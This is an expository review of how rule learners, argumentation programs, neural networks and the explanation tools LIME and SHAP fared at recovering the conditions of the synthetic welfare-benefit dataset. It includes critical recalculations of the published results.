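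Both of their papers print the distance rule the wrong way round. As printed, it would refuse every qualifying visitor of an in-patient. If half of the qualifying applicants were visiting in-patients, a quarter of all decisions would be wrong, which is incompatible with 99.8% accuracy. The distance column was probably mislabelled, and the learned rule presumably refused people who lived far from an in-patient, as the association rule of 2000 did. Their summary of the benefit also misstates the capital limit as £30,000, but the learned rule has the correct figure.

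Johnston and Governatori judged that the theory corresponds very closely to the original conditions. That judgment is generous, because a man of 62, someone who had never paid a contribution, and someone who lived next door to an out-patient's hospital would each qualify for payment under the theory. By Bench-Capon's even-chance count, a theory with these gaps would make about 17 mistakes in 2,400 cases. It made four, which suggests that the data tested the missing conditions even less often than that count assumes. Johnston and Governatori concluded much the same, that the dataset did not test them. They measured accuracy on the cases from which HeRO had learned and reported no separate test.

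They gave a second reason for the missing contributions condition. Their hypothesis language cannot express counts, so HeRO would need ten separate refusal rules. With so few errors left, each rule would correct only a handful of cases. HeRO saves time by skipping rules that cannot beat the best gain so far, but when that gain is tiny it can skip very few, and the search became too large for their computers. They suggested adding the count condition by hand or extending the language.

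HeRO was 82% accurate on single-failure data. Johnston and Governatori compared this with 77% for the neural networks and called the two approaches comparable. But the 77% came from a network trained on mixed failures, and the networks that Bench-Capon retrained on single failures reached 98%. Johnston and Governatori do not make clear whether HeRO learned new rules from the single-failure data. If it did, the fair comparison is with the retrained networks' 98%.

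HeRO's advantage is that missing rules are easy to notice. An official who knew the benefit would see at once that the list contains no rule about contributions, whereas Bench-Capon had to construct special cases and plot the output to discover that his networks ignored age.

### Two programs that argue over a case

Mined rules can also serve as arguments. In *PADUA*, Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen (2009) describe a protocol by which two programs dispute the classification of a case, each with its own database of earlier decisions. They had benefits offices in mind, where error rates are high and systematic mistakes vary from office to office. Their *Argument Based Moderation of Benefit Assessment* compares the process to the discussions in which academics settle disagreements over assessment.

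Neither program holds a fixed set of rules. Each mines its database for association rules as the dispute goes on, and has six possible moves:

| Move | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Propose rule | Offers a rule that fits the case and has enough confidence |
| Distinguish | Adds facts of the case to the other side's rule, so that its confidence falls too low |
| Counter rule | Offers a more confident rule for the opposite outcome |
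| Unwanted consequences | Points out that a rule also implies something false about the case |
| Increase confidence | Adds facts to its own rule to strengthen it |
| Withdraw unwanted consequences | Restates its rule without the false implication |

A program that has no legal move left loses, and the other side's classification stands.

The examples concern a different invented benefit, a housing allowance for retired people, which has five conditions. One condition requires three paid contributions in the last five years. In one dispute, the applicant is a man of about 70 who paid in only two of those years but also paid six years ago. The program arguing for an award draws on cases from an office that wrongly counts six years. Its opponent begins with "year 5 unpaid → refuse", at 73% confidence, and wins after 24 moves with "years 3, 4 and 5 unpaid → refuse", at 89%. Both the decision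 and the reason are sound, because nobody with three unpaid years out of five can have paid in three.

To measure accuracy, Wardeh and colleagues created databases for two offices, each with 1,500 decisions, a third of them wrong. The first office awarded the allowance to men from the age of 60. The second also gave merchant sailors and diplomats an exception meant for members of the armed forces abroad. The programs reached the correct decision in 95.8% of cases when the first office's program argued for the award, and in 92.7% when the second's did. Three classifiers that used association rules from the combined databases scored about 64%, slightly below the 66.7% of decisions in the databases that were correct. Two decision-tree programs scored 95.9% and 91.5%, so the arguing programs had no clear advantage over the better decision-tree program.

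The choice of advocate mattered most for applicants whom one office habitually misjudged. The programs decided between 88% and 100% of the sailors and diplomats correctly when the first office's program argued for the award, but only 68% to 79% when the second office's program did. In 288 of 1,500 new test cases, swapping the roles changed whether the decision was correct, and both arrangements were wrong in only five. Wardeh and colleagues therefore suggested that an office could run each dispute twice and send the disagreements to an expert, although that would mean checking about a fifth of the cases.

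These scores record which side won, regardless of the argument it used. In a 30-move dispute in *PADUA*, the applicant had missed contributions in years 1, 2 and 5. The program arguing for refusal gave the correct reason, proposing a rule that named exactly those years, at 95.3% confidence. That rule lost to one with 96.8% confidence that cited his age, residence, income, capital and paid contribution in year 3.

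Wardeh and colleagues corrected the result by having the programs first settle whether the man had paid enough contributions, then argue about the allowance. The first dispute took five moves and the second took three. But someone had to specify that the yearly contributions form one condition, which is part of the rationale a learner is supposed to find. Wardeh and colleagues left the quality of the justifications to further experiments.

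## Rule induction with and without an expert's reasons

In the housing-allowance disputes, the programs found the right reason only after somebody had specified which facts belonged together. Možina and colleagues gave a rule learner less help than this on the original hospital-visiting benefit. An expert explained a handful of individual decisions, and the learner had to use each explanation in at least one of its rules. The researchers also ran the learner without explanations, which makes it possible to distinguish what it learned from the cases alone from what the explanations added.

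### How CN2 searches for a rule

Their starting point was CN2, which Clark and Niblett (1989) introduced in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*. Clark and Niblett wanted short, readable rules from data that might contain errors, so CN2 can accept a rule that has a few exceptions. It looks for a rule for refusal as follows:

1. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and would refuse everybody.
2. It adds one test in every possible way, such as "age is below 60" or "not married to the patient".
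3. It scores the resulting rules and keeps a fixed number of the best.
4. It adds another test to each of these, scores the results, and continues until further tests bring no significant improvement. It then returns the best rule it has seen.

This method, a beam search, saves a lot of time, but it tries a pair of tests only if at least one of them did well enough alone to survive the previous round. This makes the either-or condition harder to find, because the search can drop both the distance test and the patient-type test before combining them.

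Možina and colleagues score a rule by estimating how often it will be right on new cases:

quality = (r + m × p) / (n + m)

Here *n* is the number of cases the rule covers, *r* is the number of those with the outcome it predicts, and *p* is the share of that outcome among all cases. The formula in effect adds *m* imaginary cases with average outcomes. With the default of *m* = 2, and half of all applicants refused, a rule that is right on both of its cases scores 3/4, while one that is right on all 200 of its cases scores 201/202. The formula therefore favours rules that cover many cases. CN2 also rejects any rule whose success could easily be due to chance.

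CN2 sets aside the refused applicants that each new rule covers, so mixed-failure data soon has few of them left. Bench-Capon counts only about 25 refused applicants in 2,400 who meet the conditions on marriage, absence, capital and age. In a learning set of 1,680 cases, CN2 would have to learn both the contributions and distance conditions from about 17 such applicants.

### Making the learner use a reason

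The argument-based version, ABCN2, accepts cases with a reason attached, in the form "refused because of these facts". A rule covers an ordinary case if all the rule's conditions are true of it. To cover a case with a reason attached, a rule must also include every fact named in the reason.

In the credit example, the rule "approve anyone with blond hair" fitted all three decisions. Suppose the manager explains that Mrs Brown got credit because she is rich. She still meets the blond-hair rule's condition, but the rule no longer covers her because it does not mention wealth. "Approve if rich" does cover her, and so does "approve if rich and blond", because the learner may add conditions to the manager's reason.

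ABCN2 enforces this by starting its search from the reason given for a case, instead of from an empty rule, and adding only tests that are true of that case. It deals with all the explained cases first and then learns the remaining rules in the usual way. Možina and colleagues expected this to leave fewer possibilities to search and to produce rules that made more sense to an expert.

A reason guarantees that the learner finds one good rule, but it can still learn bad ones. If only Mrs Brown's case has a reason, the learner still needs a rule that covers Miss White, who isn't rich. "Approve if blond" and "approve if she pays regularly" both fit her case, so the learner can still choose the hair rule until someone explains her case too. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, also lists arguments of the form "approved despite these facts", but the benefit experiment used only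 "because" arguments.

### Seven rounds on the welfare benefit

Možina and colleagues used 2,400 mixed-failure cases with all 52 noise features, 70% for learning and the other 720 for testing. Only Bench-Capon knew the ground-truth rule, and the other three authors ran the learner. Možina and colleagues do not name the expert who supplied the reasons, but it was presumably Bench-Capon or someone else who knew the rule.

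In the first round, without any reasons, CN2 learned six rules for refusal and reached 99% accuracy on both the learning set and the test set. In each later round, Možina and colleagues split the learning set at random ten times, each time training on one part and testing on the other, and picked the case that the learner misclassified most often. The expert explained that case, and ABCN2 learned a new set of rules.

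The expert explained that the first applicant chosen had failed because contributions 1, 4 and 5 were missing. ABCN2 returned a rule with exactly those three facts, and another for applicants who lacked contributions 2 and 3, which the expert had not mentioned. The next applicant chosen lived too far from an in-patient. Given that reason, ABCN2 learned a rule about distance and in-patients, along with another correct contribution rule (1 and 5 missing) that the reason did not cover.

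Three more explanations concerned contributions. The last explanation was about a person who lived too near an out-patient, and it produced the other half of the distance condition. The learner then made no more mistakes in the internal tests, so no cases were left to explain and the cycle stopped. Možina and colleagues report seven explained cases in total, but their account of the rounds describes only six.

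The final eleven rules reached 99.8% accuracy, with one error in 720 test cases. The table compares them with the original six.

| Condition | CN2 without reasons refuses | ABCN2 with reasons refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Anyone not married to the patient | The same |
| Absence | Anyone absent from the UK | The same |
| Capital (limit 3,000) | Anyone with more than 2,900 | The same |
| Age (60 for women, 65 for men) | Anyone aged 59 or under, and anyone over 89 | Anyone aged 59 or under |
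| Distance (limit 750) | Nobody | Visitors of in-patients beyond 735, and visitors of out-patients at 735 or less |
| Contributions (four out of five) | Anyone missing 2 and 4 | Anyone missing 2 and 4; 2 and 3; 1, 3 and 5; 1, 3 and 4; or 1, 4 and 5 |

No rule in either set includes a noise feature. CN2 also found the thresholds for age and capital itself, whereas HeRO's users had to supply them.

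The rule against applicants over 89 is plainly wrong, and Možina and colleagues do not explain it. If many qualifying applicants had been over 89, refusing them would have reduced accuracy to well below 99%. The data therefore probably contained hardly any such applicants, perhaps because the generating program drew the ages of qualifying applicants from a narrower range. The rule disappeared once the expert had explained the in-patient case, although the explanation had nothing to do with old age. Applicants over 89 would no longer be wrongly refused for their age, though no test case had revealed this error.

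### Counting what the rules miss

Možina and colleagues list the refusal rules that an ideal learner would return. Written out in full, the list has 17 rules (they counted 16), ten of them for contributions. CN2 found five of these 17, allowing for the small error on capital. The final set contains eight, again with slightly wrong thresholds, and three more contribution rules that are correct but too narrow.

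Counting rules reveals little about how many people would receive a wrong decision. The contributions condition has 32 possible payment patterns, 26 of which should lead to refusal. Možina and colleagues do not report how many of the 26 their rules cover, but the exact number follows from the rules they print. In the table below, "24" means that contributions 2 and 4 are missing and the other three are paid.

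| Contributions missing | Patterns to refuse | Caught by CN2's one rule | Caught by the five final rules | Still granted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | 24 | 23, 24 | 12, 13, 14, 15, 25, 34, 35, 45 |
| Three | 10 | 124, 234, 245 | 123, 124, 134, 135, 145, 234, 235, 245 | 125, 345 |
| Four | 5 | 1234, 1245, 2345 | All five | None |
| Five | 1 | 12345 | 12345 | None |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

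The expert's help doubled the number of patterns caught, from 8 to 16. But an applicant with any of the remaining ten patterns would still receive the benefit if they met every other condition. Those ten include eight of the ten possible ways to miss exactly two contributions. The one error in the test set involved an 84-year-old man who met all the other conditions but should have been refused because he had missed contributions 1 and 3.

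A gap this large causes only one error because few applicants in mixed-failure data fail on contributions alone. By Bench-Capon's even-chance count, about six in 2,400 would. If all 26 patterns are equally common, the final rules would wrongly pay two or three of those six applicants, or on average fewer than one in a test set of 720.

Because of the same scarcity, the actual test set understates how much the reasons helped, showing a gain of less than one percentage point. In single-failure data, one case in twelve fails only on contributions and one in twelve only on distance. CN2's six rules would wrongly pay everyone in the distance group and 18 of every 26 people in the contributions group, for an accuracy of about 86%. The final rules would score between 96% and 97%. These estimates again assume that the patterns are equally common, and they ignore the small errors in the thresholds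 and the rule about people over 89.

Part of the gap arises because the expert's first reason listed more facts than refusal required. The applicant had missed contributions 1, 4 and 5, as the reason said, but missing any two of them would have been enough. ABCN2 must include every fact in a reason, so the resulting rule applies only to people who have missed all three. If the reason had named just 4 and 5, the rule could have covered as many as eight patterns of missed contributions instead of four. The other two rules with three missing contributions may have arisen the same way, but Možina and colleagues do not print the later reasons.

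More explanations did not always improve the rules. The third round produced the correct rule for applicants missing contributions 1 and 5, but in the final set two narrower rules replaced it, each requiring a third missing contribution. Keeping the earlier rule would have let the final set catch two more patterns (15 and 125).

Možina's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Argumentirano strojno učenje* ("Argument Based Machine Learning"), describes a later safeguard. If a new reason makes the learner misclassify another case, the program shows the expert both cases. The expert can then explain why their outcomes differ and add what was missing from the reason. This corrects reasons that are too broad, but not ones that are too narrow, like the reason in the benefit experiment, because they produce no such conflict.

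### The missing pension age for men

Neither set of rules contains the higher pension age for men. Both would pay a man of 62 who met the other five conditions.

In these data, every man between 60 and 64 also failed another condition. The rule "refuse men under 65" would have been right about all of these men, but once CN2 had the other rules, adding it would not have corrected any decision. Možina and colleagues note that all machine learning methods favour short descriptions in some way, and a method that does so will leave out a rule that changes nothing. The expert could not supply the missing rule, because the expert was asked only about misclassified cases, and its absence caused none.

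However, the data did contain some evidence. The men who qualified were all at least 65, while the women could be as young as 60. Dale and Bench-Capon's data-mining tool had found the men's threshold from this pattern. But the pattern did not help learners that stop once they can account for every decision, such as CN2, ABCN2 and HeRO.

Later descriptions of the experiment have been more favorable than its published rules justify. In their 2023 guide to the benefit data, Steging and colleagues, who included Bench-Capon, write that a slightly inaccurate distance threshold was the "only blemish" on the final rules. The distance rules are almost right, but the full set also omits the pension age for men and grants the benefit for ten of the 26 deficient contribution records. The original paper is more careful, saying that the contribution rules only approximate the ideal ones and that none of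 the techniques it compares adequately discovered the significance of sex.

### Learning from wrong decisions

Možina and colleagues cite research suggesting that 20% may be a low estimate of the share of real benefit decisions that are wrong. To measure how such errors affect their learners, they gave some of the learning cases a random outcome and tested the resulting rules on correctly decided cases. They repeated this ten times for each level of noise. A random outcome is correct half the time, so their "20% noise" means that about 10% of the decisions are wrong.

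| Cases given a random outcome | Decisions actually wrong | CN2 accuracy | ABCN2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | About 5% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| 20% | About 10% | 88.7% | 92.0% |
| 40% | About 20% | 83.3% | 85.0% |

ABCN2 led at every noise level, and its largest lead was 3.3 points, at 20% noise. Its lead was 1.7 points at the noise level in the bottom row, which matches the cited error rate for real decisions.

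The comparison somewhat favours ABCN2, because Možina and colleagues chose the explained cases using clean data and kept the outcomes of those cases correct. With real decisions, they would have had to choose the cases from data that already contained the mistakes, and the case a learner misclassifies most often might be one that the office decided wrongly. An expert could then spot the mistake. Možina reports that in a separate experiment on classifying animals, the program picked out a sea snake whose record turned out to contain an error.

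The test measured only accuracy. Možina and colleagues do not print the rules that either program learned from the noisy data, so readers cannot check which conditions those rules included. High accuracy on data like these does not show that a program learned all six conditions. By Bench-Capon's count, a model that applied only two of them correctly would score 91.7%, almost the same as ABCN2 at 20% noise. ABCN2's errors may have had causes other than missing conditions, such as false rules that refused qualifying applicants. But the scores do not justify Steging and colleagues' conclusion that the method is "highly robust" if they mean that it recovers the rationale as well as the decisions.

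### Does the expert give the answer away?

The experiment was meant to discover the rule behind a set of decisions, but the expert's reasons were parts of that rule. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of such work, calls it unsurprising that learning improves when cases come with reasons.

The distance condition supports the objection. CN2 on its own found neither half of it. The in-patient half appeared as soon as the expert had explained an in-patient case, and the out-patient half appeared only after the expert had explained an out-patient case. The learner presumably chose the threshold of 735, since an expert who knew the rule would have said 750. But the expert supplied the link between distance and patient type, which is the hard part of the condition.

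The learner inferred more on its own about contributions. The first reason concerned contributions 1, 4 and 5, and the learner also found a correct rule about 2 and 3. Možina's animal experiment shows more clearly how a learner can complete a partial reason. The expert explained that a tortoise is a reptile because it has a backbone and lays eggs, which is also true of birds and many fish. ABCN2 added the conditions that the animal has no feathers and is not aquatic, which excluded both groups. After that explanation and one for a newt, accuracy on the test set rose from just over 90% to 100%.

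In reply to the objection, Možina and colleagues argue that the expert has little to do and that ABCN2 selects which decisions the expert must explain. Benefits offices normally record some justification for each decision, often a very short one, so the reasons already exist, but there are thousands of them and most would add nothing. ABCN2 first learns what it can without them and then identifies the few decisions whose reasons it needs, which in this experiment were six or seven out of 1,680. Možina and colleagues contrast this with CATO, a system for arguing from legal precedents, where representing the cases took a very large effort. Možina adds in his thesis that people find it much easier to explain one case than to state a general theory.

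This is a good answer to the worry about the expert's workload, but it does less to show that the learner discovers a rationale. If an office wants a readable version of rules that its staff already understand, borrowing their reasons is sensible. But Možina and colleagues also hoped to find out whether officials follow a different rule in practice from the one in the books, including cases of systematic bias. Official reasons are a poor guide to that, because an office that quietly treated one group more harshly would still write "insufficient contributions" on the file, and ABCN2 would have to build a rule around those words.

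Random reasons are another way to test what the expert adds. In his thesis, Možina attached meaningless reasons to up to 20 cases in each of 25 standard datasets, which did not include the welfare benefit data. Accuracy hardly changed, and he concluded that an expert's imperfect reasons are unlikely to do much harm. But if meaningless reasons barely affect accuracy, accuracy cannot show whether the reasons behind a set of rules were good. He did not examine how the random reasons affected the rules themselves.

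The claim that the program picks the cases that matter also has a limit, because the program looks for them only among its own mistakes. It stopped asking about the benefit when its internal tests showed no more errors, although ten contribution patterns and the pension age for men were still missing. In *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, Možina (2018) acknowledges that the procedure generally overlooks cases that the model classifies correctly but explains wrongly or unacceptably, and that he had not yet found a good way to select them.

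## The 2021 replication: modern networks, targeted tests and explanation tools

In 2021 Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated Bench-Capon's experiment with modern software to find out whether his networks had missed two of the six conditions only because the methods of 1993 were crude and 2,400 training cases were too few. They built test cases in advance from their knowledge of the rule, whereas Možina's procedure looked for instructive cases only among the learner's mistakes. Their tests could therefore also reveal conditions that the learner had missed but whose absence caused almost no mistakes.

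### The replication and its results

Steging and colleagues kept the three network shapes from 1993 but had to choose the settings the original paper left out. They used scikit-learn, a standard software library; Adam, a common modern training method; and the sigmoid function, which turns each node's total into a number between 0 and 1 and was the usual choice in 1993.

They trained the networks on 2,400 cases and on 50,000, with both mixed-failure and single-failure data at each size. For every combination they generated new data and trained a new network 50 times, whereas Bench-Capon had reported a single network of each depth. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. A network that ignored the tested condition would score 42.5 on Age-Gender and 50 on Patient-Distance.

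| Training data | Hidden layers | Mixed-failure test | Single-failure test | Age-Gender | Patient-Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | One | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 mixed | Two | 98.87 | 72.56 | 53.19 | 50.06 |
| 2,400 mixed | Three | 98.92 | 70.97 | 50.45 | 50.03 |
| 2,400 single | One | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 2,400 single | Two | 95.50 | 89.40 | 85.62 | 83.09 |
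| 2,400 single | Three | 93.95 | 86.34 | 83.81 | 74.57 |
| 50,000 mixed | One | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 mixed | Two | 99.79 | 83.49 | 65.04 | 66.50 |
| 50,000 mixed | Three | 99.78 | 82.89 | 64.45 | 64.20 |
| 50,000 single | One | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |
| 50,000 single | Two | 99.28 | 98.06 | 97.75 | 96.53 |
| 50,000 single | Three | 98.95 | 97.50 | 96.72 | 95.73 |

The first three rows confirm the 1993 result. Networks trained on 2,400 mixed-failure cases were about 99% accurate on similar cases but scored 50% on Patient-Distance. The second score varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over the 50 runs, so nearly every network ignored the condition. On Age-Gender, the networks did slightly better than a network that ignored age would. Assuming they paid everyone who qualified, they refused only about one in six of the applicants who were too young, even though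 the test set includes five-year-olds.

Training on 2,400 single-failure cases raised most of the scores on the dedicated test sets to about 85%. However, the networks scored only about 90% on single-failure cases, where Bench-Capon's had scored 98%. Without his settings, the cause of the difference can't be determined. The three-layer networks' results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of nine points on the mixed-failure test. Roughly the same spread would result if two of the 50 networks gave every applicant the same answer. In 1993, the three-layer network never finished training on this kind of data.

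### What more data changed

With 50,000 mixed-failure cases, accuracy rose to 99.8% on similar cases and to between 60% and 67% on the dedicated test sets. The networks had begun to use distance and patient type, but they still got at least a third of the dedicated cases wrong.

The improvement was so small because of how the program generates cases. With the published value ranges, 2,400 mixed-failure cases contain on average about one applicant who fails only on distance, and 50,000 contain about 22, while 50,000 single-failure cases contain more than 4,000. Men aged 60 to 64 who fail only on age are even rarer, with about one in 50,000 mixed-failure cases and about 160 in 50,000 single-failure cases.

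The networks trained on 50,000 single-failure cases scored between 95% and 99% on both dedicated test sets. Steging and colleagues also plotted the three-layer networks' average output against age. The output now switched from refusal to award at 60 for women and 65 for men.

The kind of training cases mattered more than their number. At every depth, networks trained on 2,400 single failures beat networks trained on 50,000 mixed failures on the single-failure test and on both dedicated sets. On the mixed-failure test, the networks trained on single failures did worse, scoring 94% to 96% while the others scored 99.8%. Choosing between the two by accuracy on ordinary mixed-failure cases would therefore mean choosing the networks with the worse rationale. These differences are averages over 50 runs and are much larger than those that led Bench-Capon to suspect the same effect.

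The two dedicated test sets do not cover the other four conditions. In his bachelor's thesis *Responsible AI*, which Steging supervised, Rijsbosch built a separate test set for each of the six conditions. The table shows his averages over 100 runs for networks with one hidden layer, trained on datasets of the original size.

| Condition tested | Trained on mixed failures | Trained on single failures |
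|---|---|---|
| Age | 59.2% | 85.7% |
| Contributions | 76.9% | 92.8% |
| Marriage | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Absence | 85.2% | 96.1% |
| Capital | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| Distance | 50.5% | 86.1% |

The networks trained on mixed failures did not fully learn even the marriage condition, which depends on a single yes-or-no fact. Bench-Capon's networks probably had similar faults, since they did worse on single failures than they would have by applying four conditions perfectly.

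Rijsbosch also tried the usual remedies on networks trained on mixed failures, but none produced a network that applied all six conditions. Adding nodes to the hidden layers raised accuracy on single failures from about 74% to at most 80%. Removing all 52 noise features raised it to about 85%, and enlarging the training set raised it to about 90%. Networks with additional layers did not finish training.

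### Only the two hard conditions

To test whether these networks were unable to represent the conditions on age and distance, Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to those two conditions and the four features they depend on, and removed all the noise features. They trained the same three network shapes on 50,000 cases of this simplified benefit.

The networks now scored above 99.6% on Age-Gender and between 97.7% and 99.1% on Patient-Distance. Mixed-failure training worked almost as well as single-failure training. The networks could evidently represent both conditions, so something else must have caused their failure on the full benefit.

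Less noise is one possible cause, but Rijsbosch's networks still had trouble after he removed the noise. The other change, as Steging and colleagues point out, is that a refused applicant can now fail at most two conditions instead of six. The published value ranges imply that about 44% of refused applicants in the simplified mixed-failure data fail exactly one condition, compared with less than 1% in the full version. The outcome in thousands of training cases therefore depended on distance alone.

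### The three-step method and its limits

From these experiments, Steging and colleagues drew a general method for evaluating a model's rationale:

1. Measure the model's accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the field to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one part of the rationale.
3. Evaluate the model on these sets, by its accuracy and by comparing its outputs with the expected ones.

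The results can then guide a change in the training data, such as the switch to single failures. The method needs only a model's decisions, so it works for any kind of learner.

The dedicated sets are less direct than the software unit tests to which Steging and colleagues compare them. A programmer who has written a function for calculating pensionable age can call it with chosen inputs, such as a man of 64 and a man of 65. A neural network has no separate part for pensionable age, so a dedicated set has to test it through the network's decision on the whole claim. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet specify how to construct the sets.

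The accuracy check in step 1 can exclude the better model. A pass mark of 98% on mixed-failure cases, for example, would exclude the networks trained on 2,400 single failures and keep those trained on 2,400 mixed failures.

Two calculations, which do not appear in their papers but follow from their published data ranges, show what a high score can hide. A model that ignores age and distance but applies the other four conditions perfectly would, as already noted, be about 99.8% accurate on mixed-failure data. Its share of wrong decisions is:

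1/6 × 6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 ≈ 0.0023

The first fraction is the share of cases that the program assigns to fail on age or distance, and the others are the chances of meeting the conditions on contributions, marriage, absence and capital. The networks trained on 50,000 mixed-failure cases had the same accuracy as this model. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, repeats Bench-Capon's figure of 98.95% for a model that knows only four conditions, but that figure is too low for these four conditions in the paper's own data.

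The other calculation concerns the Age-Gender set. It covers 20 ages, from 5 to 100 in steps of five, for each sex, which makes 40 equally common combinations. Suppose a model ignores sex and uses a pensionable age of 60 for everybody. It is wrong about men aged 60 and right about everyone else in the set:

39/40 = 97.5%

A model that paid men from the age of 61 would even score 100%, because the set contains no men between 60 and 65.

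In a later summary, Steging and colleagues report an average Age-Gender score of 97.66% for networks trained on 50,000 single failures, and conclude that these networks were able to learn the condition. A network that ignored sex would have scored almost the same. The plots are better evidence because they show separate thresholds for men and women. Reporting the accuracy for men aged 60 separately would also settle the matter, since a network that ignored sex would get all of them wrong. But a tester would think to check this only if they already suspected that sex mattered at that age.

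### How LIME and SHAP assign importance

Explanation tools might avoid this dependence on an expert, because using them to examine a trained model doesn't require knowing the rule. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, which appeared at the JURIX conference on legal information systems in December 2021, Steging and colleagues applied two of the most widely used tools to their networks. Both tools explain one decision at a time by scoring how far each feature pushed the model towards it.

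To explain a model's output for a case, LIME makes many copies of the case, changes some of the facts in each, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to these outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original case. Each feature's weight in the sum is its importance. If small changes in capital often change the output, capital gets a large weight, while a noise feature that never changes the output gets a weight near zero. The sum describes the model's behaviour only for cases similar to the original.

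SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The features are the players. For any set *S* of features, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) defines a value *v*(*S*) as the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's values and the others take every possible value. One can then reveal the applicant's facts one at a time and credit each fact with the change it causes:

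credit of feature *i* = *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)

A fact's credit depends on which facts came before it, so SHAP averages the credit over every possible order. With 64 features there are too many orders to go through, so practical versions estimate the average.

Suppose an applicant meets the other five conditions, lives near the hospital and is visiting an in-patient. Only the distance condition is uncertain, and half of all combinations of distance and patient type satisfy it. Before SHAP reveals either fact, the average output of a correct model is 0.5. Revealing the patient type leaves it at 0.5, because the distance is still unknown. Revealing the distance then raises it to 1, so distance gets a credit of 0.5 and patient type gets none. In the opposite order the credits are swapped, so each feature's average credit is 0.25.

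This improves on inverting the network. Steging and colleagues point out that inversion would give both features 0.5, as if they were irrelevant.

### What the tools revealed about the networks

Steging and colleagues used SHAP to explain each network's decisions on 500 mixed-failure cases, then averaged the scores to rank the features. LIME does not provide a summary of this kind, so they examined ten LIME explanations for each combination of network and training data, 120 in all, and found nothing that contradicted the SHAP results. The table summarizes the SHAP rankings for networks with one hidden layer.

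| Training data | SHAP ranking | Patient-Distance accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 mixed | Sex and patient type missing from the top 20, distance level with the noise features | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single | Relevant features prominent, apart from sex | 85.8% |
| 50,000 mixed | Relevant features prominent, including distance and patient type but not sex | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single | Relevant features prominent, with sex also above the noise features | 97.2% |

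For the small mixed-failure dataset, SHAP exposed the fault, because a reader who knew the rule would notice at once that patient type was missing. SHAP also separated most of the relevant features from 52 irrelevant ones more cleanly than inverting the network did.

For the large mixed-failure dataset, the ranking looked right although the network's rationale was wrong. The low score for sex did not reveal the error, because sex affects the outcome only for applicants aged 60 to 64 and a low score was to be expected. The network used distance and patient type, but incorrectly. Steging and colleagues concluded that one can "know what is important without knowing why".

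The either-or example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has the distance condition backwards, so that it refuses the visitor who lives near an in-patient. The average output is again 0.5 before SHAP reveals any facts, and the output is 0 once it has revealed both, so each feature scores −0.25. The usual SHAP summary averages the sizes of the scores and ignores their signs, so it would be identical for the correct model and the reversed one. Scores for a single case would keep the sign but would not show the threshold or how the two facts combine. Age could likewise score highly in a network that switched from refusal to award at 45 instead of 60.

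One of the individual explanations came closer to revealing the problem. It concerned a woman of 84 who lived 74 miles from an out-patient and had missed only her first contribution. The network trained on 50,000 mixed failures correctly awarded her the benefit. LIME and SHAP both counted the missing contribution against her, as they should, but gave little importance to distance or patient type, even though the SHAP summary for the same network ranked both highly. Only a reader who knew the distance condition would have found this suspicious.

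Rijsbosch found an even more misleading result on another benefit, modelled on Dutch childcare benefit. He chose it because of a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, who used a self-learning model to score the risk of fraud, wrongly pursued thousands of families. His version has six conditions, 15 relevant features and 85 noise features. A network trained on 28,000 mixed-failure cases was 98.6% accurate on similar cases, but only 62.9% accurate on the condition about nationality and residence permits and 69.2% on the one about childcare hours and rates. The SHAP summary still showed the network using every relevant feature. Rijsbosch warned that someone who didn't know the field well enough might accept the network more readily after seeing the summary.

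SHAP may have described both networks accurately. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct outcome from the features that influence the model's prediction, which may include false clues. An explanation tool is meant to identify the second kind, so SHAP could correctly show that a network relied on distance even if the network applied the distance condition wrongly.

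### Newer tests of explanation tools against known rules

Recent work has also found cases where SHAP misrepresents the model itself. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes these errors to SHAP's averaging, which includes combinations of facts that have no bearing on the decision being explained. For example, suppose a model gives a score of 1 to anyone with fact A. Without A, it gives 0 to people with fact B and 4 to people without it. Someone with both facts scores 1, and would still score 1 without B.

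The average over all four combinations is 1.5. Revealing A first lowers it to 1, a change of −0.5, and revealing B then changes nothing. Revealing B first lowers it to 0.5, a change of −1, and revealing A then raises it by 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives A a score of 0 and B a score of −0.5, although A alone guaranteed the result. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) also gives examples in which the only relevant feature scores zero and irrelevant ones do not. Such models are constructed deliberately, so they prove that SHAP can fail this way but not how often it does.

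Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, measured how often such tools identify the right features. They generated random formulas from yes-or-no facts and calculated how responsible each fact was for the result. A fact's responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before changing this one reverses the result. If an applicant was refused only for being absent, absence has a responsibility of 1. If the applicant was also refused for not being married to the patient, each of the two facts has a responsibility of 1/2.

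The tools did badly on non-monotonic formulas, in which the same fact can count for or against the outcome depending on the others, as distance does in the welfare benefit. Shapley values identified the right features in 40% of cases with three facts and 15% with ten. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, never reached 4%, and much of that gap probably comes from the estimation or its settings. The researchers' own tool, B-ReX, was designed for the task and scored 75% with three facts but only 38% with ten. These figures assume that responsibility is the correct measure of importance, and responsibility is exactly what B-ReX estimates.

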